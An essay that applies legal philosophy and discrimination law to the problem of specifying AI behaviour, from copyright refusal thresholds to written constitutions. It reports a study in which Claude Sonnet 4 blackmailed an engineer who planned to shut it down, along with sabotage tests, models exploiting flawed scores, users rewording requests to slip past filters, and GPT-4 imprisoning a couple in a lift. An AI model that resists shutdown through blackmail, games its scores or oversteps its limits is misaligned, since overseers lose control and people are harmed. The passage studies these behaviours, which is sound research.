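The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a ban on vehicles in a park to show that a rule can leave some cases unsettled. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) recounts, the ban clearly covers cars, but it is doubtful whether it covers bicycles and toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of a rule's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra, where he thought judges have to use their discretion.

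Hart took the term "open texture" from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who used it in 1945 for the way even a seemingly precise word can leave unforeseen cases unsettled. Waismann asked, for example, what we would say if a cat grew to a gigantic size. We have no rule for that because we have never needed one. Ordinary vagueness is different because it involves known disagreements, such as how many grains make a heap. A drafter can remove all the vagueness she knows about and still leave gaps for cases she hasn't imagined. Copyright lawyers met such a case when they had to decide whether a model that can recite a song contains a copy of it.

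*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that legislators use vague words such as "reasonable" and "fair" to leave decisions to the courts. An engineer who replaces such a word with a number therefore takes over a decision that the legislature gave to judges.

Hart's distinction also limits the argument, because much of what a chatbot produces falls in the core. It is clear, for example, that printing all of *The Cold Lighthouse* for a pirate infringes and that writing an original poem about gravel does not. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) adds that precedents settle parts of the penumbra over time, since later judges can follow a court's ruling on bicycles. This happens slowly in copyright, partly because juries decide some of the hardest questions without giving reasons.

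### Whether a verdict finds the answer or makes it

In an 1897 lecture, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes said that by "the law" he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He was speaking to future lawyers, whose clients would want to know what might happen to them. A developer wants to know the same thing. On Holmes's theory, the verdict *V* is a future event and a refusal target is a forecast of it. Like a weather forecast, it can be useful even if nothing has yet settled the outcome.

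Hart objected that this theory can't describe what a judge does, since a judge who asks what the law requires isn't trying to predict her own behaviour. Ronald Dworkin went further and argued that even hard cases usually have a right answer, which follows from the principles that best fit and justify the existing law. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin thought this principle was already part of the law when the judges applied it.

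Holmes's and Dworkin's theories would lead a developer to treat the *Sedlik* jury's verdict differently. On Holmes's theory, the finding of no infringement is the result the developer should have predicted. On Dworkin's, the jurors may have got the law wrong, as two of the appeals judges believed, in which case a model trained on their verdict would learn the mistake.

The argument about targets holds under both theories because it assumes only that the developer can't work out every answer beforehand from the information she has. Dworkin imagined a judge who could, and called him Hercules because the work would require superhuman powers and a theory of the entire legal system. AI models may eventually reason about law better than any human judge, but a threshold on a similarity score can't do the kind of reasoning Dworkin had in mind.

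### Targets that change

Copilot's 150-character limit settles its answers in advance, but some targets are less rigid. A developer can revise a target when the law changes, for example on the day the Ninth Circuit decides *Sedlik*. But each revision comes after the decision that prompted it, so the system applies the old answer until its target is revised.

A target can also depend on a growing collection of decided cases. If *P*ₜ is the set of decisions available at time *t*, the score becomes *s*(*x*, *y*, *R*, *P*ₜ). The program stays the same, but its answers can change as courts add to *P*ₜ. A machine can therefore check a target even when nobody has permanently settled its answers. However, the collection can't contain the verdict on the case being scored.

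*XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a program that avoids choosing between possible meanings. To distinguish robbery from snatch theft, a court must consider how closely the stolen object clung to the victim's body, which nobody can describe objectively. The program returns a separate answer for each level of closeness. A user can then rule some out, for instance with a photograph showing a gap between the victim's handbag and her waist. A similar program might report that *Hot Seat* infringes if the burning furniture is expression and does not if it is an idea. That report would be accurate, but a chatbot would still have to release the film or withhold it.

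The developer could leave that decision to a person. Suppose a chatbot produces a million outputs a day and sends 1 percent of them to reviewers, who spend ten minutes on each. That would take about 1,700 hours a day, or more than 200 people working full time. If it sent one output in 10,000, two people could do the reviews. The argument no longer applies if a person decides the doubtful cases, but the machine still has to identify those cases and can miss some.

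### Safe margins and the cost of rules

A difference between a target and a norm is not always harmful. A restaurant that throws away all its fish after one day wastes some good fish, but it is unlikely to serve any that has gone bad. A developer can leave the same kind of margin. Suppose a court would find infringement whenever its own view of the similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least *c*, and the developer's score is never more than *e* away from the court's view. If she sets the threshold at

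*τ* = *c* − *e*,

no infringing output can pass. With *c* = 0.7 and *e* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.6. The system may then refuse lawful outputs that the court would place between 0.5 and 0.7, but it will not allow any infringing ones.

A model can be sure of complying with a norm by meeting a fixed target score, provided that the score's maximum error, *e*, is known and refusing is always permissible. Word overlap fails the first condition. A paraphrase can take the creative part of a page while sharing only "his" and "the" with it, so *e* is nearly as large as the whole scale, and a margin that wide would block almost everything.

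In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow asks when a margin of this sort, or any other rule, is worth its cost. He points out that rules cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply and make it harder for people to predict whether they are complying. If a rule costs *F* more to write and saves *a* each time someone applies it, it becomes cheaper than the standard after *F*/*a* uses. A rule that costs $10 million more to write and saves $50,000 per dispute pays for itself after 200 disputes.

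A chatbot may produce 200 outputs in a second, and that volume seems to favour rules for AI, but only where the cases raise the same question. Requests for song lyrics are much alike, so one rule can cover most of them, whereas disputes over whether a plot is an idea or expression have little in common, and each might need its own rule. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly lists tax and financial regulation among the subjects that suit computer code, and gives a dispute over artistic expression as an example of one that doesn't call for it.

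Kaplow also warned against comparing a crude rule with a subtle standard, because a legislator can write a rule with as many distinctions as a judge would draw. A developer with enough money could therefore bring her target very close to the verdicts, at least in the cases she can foresee. AI judges strengthen the case for standards by making them cheaper to apply, but the saving is real only to the extent that the AI judge agrees with the court.

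### How strongly training pushes

A flaw in a target may do little damage if the model rarely comes across it. Suppose one output in 10,000 violates the norm but gets a perfect score. If the system writes *n* outputs, releases the one with the highest score, and the flawed one always wins, the probability of releasing a violation is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

The probability is 0.01 percent with one attempt, 1 percent with 100, and 63 percent with 10,000. Training with rewards has a comparable effect because it makes high-scoring outputs more likely in the next round. Users can also raise the probability by rewording a request until something gets past the filter.

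Training pressure leads to violations only if they score better than compliant outputs, or are easier to produce at the same score. The model also has to produce them by chance during training. A violation with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would almost certainly not appear in a billion attempts. Experiments on over-optimised scoring models confirm that training pressure can lead to violations, but how much training a particular target allows before they appear depends on how common its flaws are and how much exploiting them raises the score.

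In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a failure that requires no such loophole. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. It misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1 percent.

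However, training on situations like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. Training on conversations in which people asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas matched the best test result with one twenty-eighth of the data, and produced the best overall result in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work, and they experimented mainly on two older models.

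A developer who looked only at the test would have considered the near copies a success. The model had learned to behave well in situations like the tested ones and had changed little elsewhere, without exploiting a flaw in the test. Similarly, a model trained to refuse requests for 10,000 novels might still recite another one. A model can therefore meet a target without complying with the norm, even when training does not push it to exploit the target's flaws.

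### Discrimination law

Discrimination law is a useful comparison because computer scientists have proposed many numerical definitions of fairness. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) compares these definitions with the decisions of European courts.

European Union law prohibits direct and indirect discrimination. An employer discriminates directly by treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, for example if a company excludes part-time workers from its pension scheme when most of them are women. The complainant must show that the rule causes or is likely to cause harm, that the harm falls significantly on a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with the effect on others in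 a similar situation. The employer can defend the rule by showing that it is a necessary and proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim.

Courts that use statistics have to decide whom to count. In one case about part-time work, the Court of Justice rejected statistics for Berlin because the disputed rule applied throughout Germany. In another, a German court accepted statistics for Bavaria because the rule applied only to civil servants there.

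They also have to decide how large a disparity is too large. The Court of Justice usually uses phrases such as "considerably more" women than men. Before considering any justification, it has found enough evidence of discrimination where women made up 80, 87, 87.9 or 89 percent of the people affected. One of its advisers thought 60 percent would probably be too low. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the law avoids fixed thresholds by design, an approach they call "contextual equality".

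The percentages alone are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a threshold of 80 percent would fit all of them. Choosing what to compare is harder to automate. In the *Seymour-Smith* case, a British rule allowed employees to complain of unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In the workforce, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women qualified, and the Court thought the difference too small to show discrimination. But by the same figures, 22.6 percent of men and 31.1 percent of women did not qualify, so women were 38 percent more likely to be excluded. The Court recommended comparing men and women both among those who qualified and among those who did not, but it has often looked at only one of these groups.

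Wachter and colleagues propose a measure that follows the Court's recommendation, which they call conditional demographic disparity. Take all the people who share some set of attributes *R*. Let *A*ᵣ be the protected group's share of those who got the benefit, and *D*ᵣ its share of those who did not. There is a disparity if

*D*ᵣ > *A*ᵣ.

They illustrate it with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, using figures for six departments.

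| | Women among those admitted | Women among those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All six departments combined | 32% | 46% |
| Department A alone | 15% | 6% |
| Weighted average of the departments | 42% | 40% |

The combined figures appear to show bias against women because women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes. The apparent bias disappears when each department is considered separately.

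Statistics can't show whether to compare within departments. If the university had given fewer places to the subjects that women preferred, comparing within departments would hide the unfairness. Courts face a similar choice when they filter a work in a copyright case, since they must decide what to disregard before they measure what is left. Wachter and colleagues want judges to make that choice and treat the measure as evidence, and they want companies to use the measure as an early warning. Their proposal therefore leaves more room for automation than their title suggests. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compares fairness measures with the reasoning of the Court of Justice and finds that both often leave their normative assumptions unstated.

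Discrimination is harder than copyright to turn into a refusal target for two reasons. First, a filter that checks one output at a time can't detect indirect discrimination, because the evidence lies in a pattern of decisions. Second, a chatbot can avoid infringing copyright by refusing, but there may be no similarly safe way to avoid discrimination. An employer who always favours women to avoid complaints may discriminate against men. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically gave priority to equally qualified women in jobs where they were underrepresented.

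### Norms without courts or reference works

Copyright gives a developer a work to compare with the output and a court that can settle disputes, but many other norms provide neither. Suppose the woman who wrote *The Cold Lighthouse* shows a chatbot a dull draft of her next book. Honesty requires the chatbot to tell her it is dull. Kindness might require it to say so gently, or to begin with the pictures, which are good. The developer has no reference text to show whether the reply was kind enough, and no court will decide the question.

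Holmes's theory doesn't help here, because there is no verdict to predict. A developer can ask people to rate the chatbot's answers, but those raters have no authority to settle the question. *Metis AI* (2026) uses the term "normative open texture" for tasks that depend on vague, changing or contested norms. Its example is a person deciding whether her own project has made "reasonable progress" under the terms of a grant. The paper also cites the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argued in 1956 that people can legitimately disagree forever about concepts such as fairness and art. For norms like these, a developer has to choose whose judgment the target should match before she can measure how often the two differ.

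Other difficulties in copyright do not apply to honesty. Whether a chatbot is honest doesn't usually depend on which country it is in or who holds the rights to a work. A developer can also check many factual statements without asking anyone else to judge them. The failure of word-matching filters in copyright is therefore weak evidence that honesty is as hard to specify.

Under copyright, a chatbot can keep a safe margin by refusing more than it must, though a reader who is refused a poem might be disappointed. But a chatbot that refuses to tell a patient about a dangerous combination of medicines could cause serious harm, so the same margin would violate a norm of care.

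### Fixed rules and written principles

Developers disagree about how to specify behaviour under such norms. Fixed rules work best where the law already specifies most of the required behaviour. *Closing the Loop* proposes training legal AI with rewards based on formally verified law, meaning legal rules written so that a computer can check them mathematically. It distinguishes questions about matters such as deadlines, taxes and eligibility for benefits from questions involving open texture. Training a model hard on deadline questions is much less of a problem, because the highest-scoring answer is also the correct one if the programmers have encoded the rule properly.

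Large AI companies also write general principles and leave the model to apply them to particular requests. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) describes how two companies handle conflicts between principles. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ranks its rules in a "chain of command", although a model may still face hard choices about which rule or value comes first. The original version of Anthropic's constitution, its written principles for Claude, gave little guidance on such conflicts, and Anthropic tried to correct this in the 2026 revision. Anthropic supplements its principles with a flat ban on reciting modern lyrics.

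The best evidence for this approach comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who trained a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. The model's rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later training with rewards. These results suggest that principles can influence behaviour in situations that nobody listed.

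The study doesn't show that principles work better than equally well-taught rules, because it did not compare the two. The quality of the examples also mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer in the conversations about users' dilemmas to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. The tests involved blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, which are clearly wrong, so they provide little evidence about how a model would handle the penumbra of unclear cases, where a developer needs judgment most.

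### Interpretive methods from law

Written principles don't specify who interprets them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. GPT-4 locked a couple inside to protect them after hearing that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. Asimov's laws forbid a robot from letting people come to harm but don't specify whether it may imprison them.

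The researchers then measured how often AI judges disagree about such principles. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules and asked five models whether the chatbot's answers in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85 percent of them.

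Those figures probably overstate the problem for Anthropic's actual training. The original principles were used to pick the better of two answers, while the rules were yes-or-no tests of a single answer. It is also unclear how a conversation about spreadsheets could show a desire for humanity's benefit. The five models are well behind current ones, too.

Lawyers use interpretive canons, which are conventions for reading legal texts, to limit disagreements of this kind. He, Nadeem and colleagues tried twelve strategies based on these canons and on theories of interpretation, including a narrow reading that stays close to the text and a broad one based on its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, telling all the models to use the same strategy generally reduced disagreement, though some strategies worked much better than others.

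They also had a model reword five rules, and measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the interpreters answer yes, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 when all the interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. In this experiment, one model played twelve interpreters, each using a different strategy. The table gives the average entropy over 5,000 conversations for two of the rules, slightly shortened.

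| Original rule | Entropy | Revised rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, independence and property rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe anyone's privacy, independence or property rights | 0.096 |

An entropy of 0.41 is about what one dissenter among the twelve interpreters would produce, so even the original wording did not split them evenly. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But "respect" can require action, whereas "do not infringe" only forbids it, so part of the improvement may have come from asking an easier question. A rule that every answer must contain fewer than 1,000 words would produce almost perfect agreement without protecting anyone's privacy. He, Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge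 that consistency does not guarantee that a rule works as its author intended.

Kolt and colleagues want developers to borrow more from law than its methods of interpretation. They suggest designing AI to follow the law itself, so that an AI agent building a website would respect copyright whether or not the law formally applies to the agent. They also suggest borrowing legal relationships, such as a legal agent's duty of loyalty to the person they act for. Their main reason is legitimacy, because legislatures and courts make law through public procedures, while companies write most AI specifications with little public involvement.

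That is a good reason to prefer a law to a company's private rule where both cover the same question, but it does not make the law easier to apply. Kolt and colleagues list decisions a developer would still have to make, including which country's law to follow and how to interpret it. These choices can decide whether *Hot Seat* infringes. Kolt and colleagues also call legal compliance a "lower bound", which leaves room for norms such as kindness that the law mostly ignores.

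### Collections of cases

Another proposal, *Case Repositories* (2023), which OpenAI helped to fund, would specify AI behaviour mainly through examples. Experts, members of the public and language models would build a collection of precedents. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), researchers begin with a few cases and ask experts which features matter. A language model then varies those features to create more cases. In copyright, it might change who is asking for a page of *The Cold Lighthouse*, how much they want and what they plan to do with it.

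Supporters argue that people often agree about a particular case when they can't agree on a principle. A critic and a publisher might both accept a two-line quotation in a review without sharing a theory of fair use. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls this approach promising because it could accommodate different values and give a model more detailed guidance than a short list of principles would. Its author has since begun working with the researchers. *Case Repositories* describes its work as an early attempt and presents cases as an addition to written principles, not a replacement.

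*Case Law Grounding* (2023) describes how a decision-maker could use such a collection by retrieving past cases and then selecting the ones that apply. A program that does this faces the same problem copyright filters were supposed to solve, because it has to decide which past case is most similar to the new one in the respects that matter. A search based on shared words might match the critic's request with the pirate's, since both ask for the same page.
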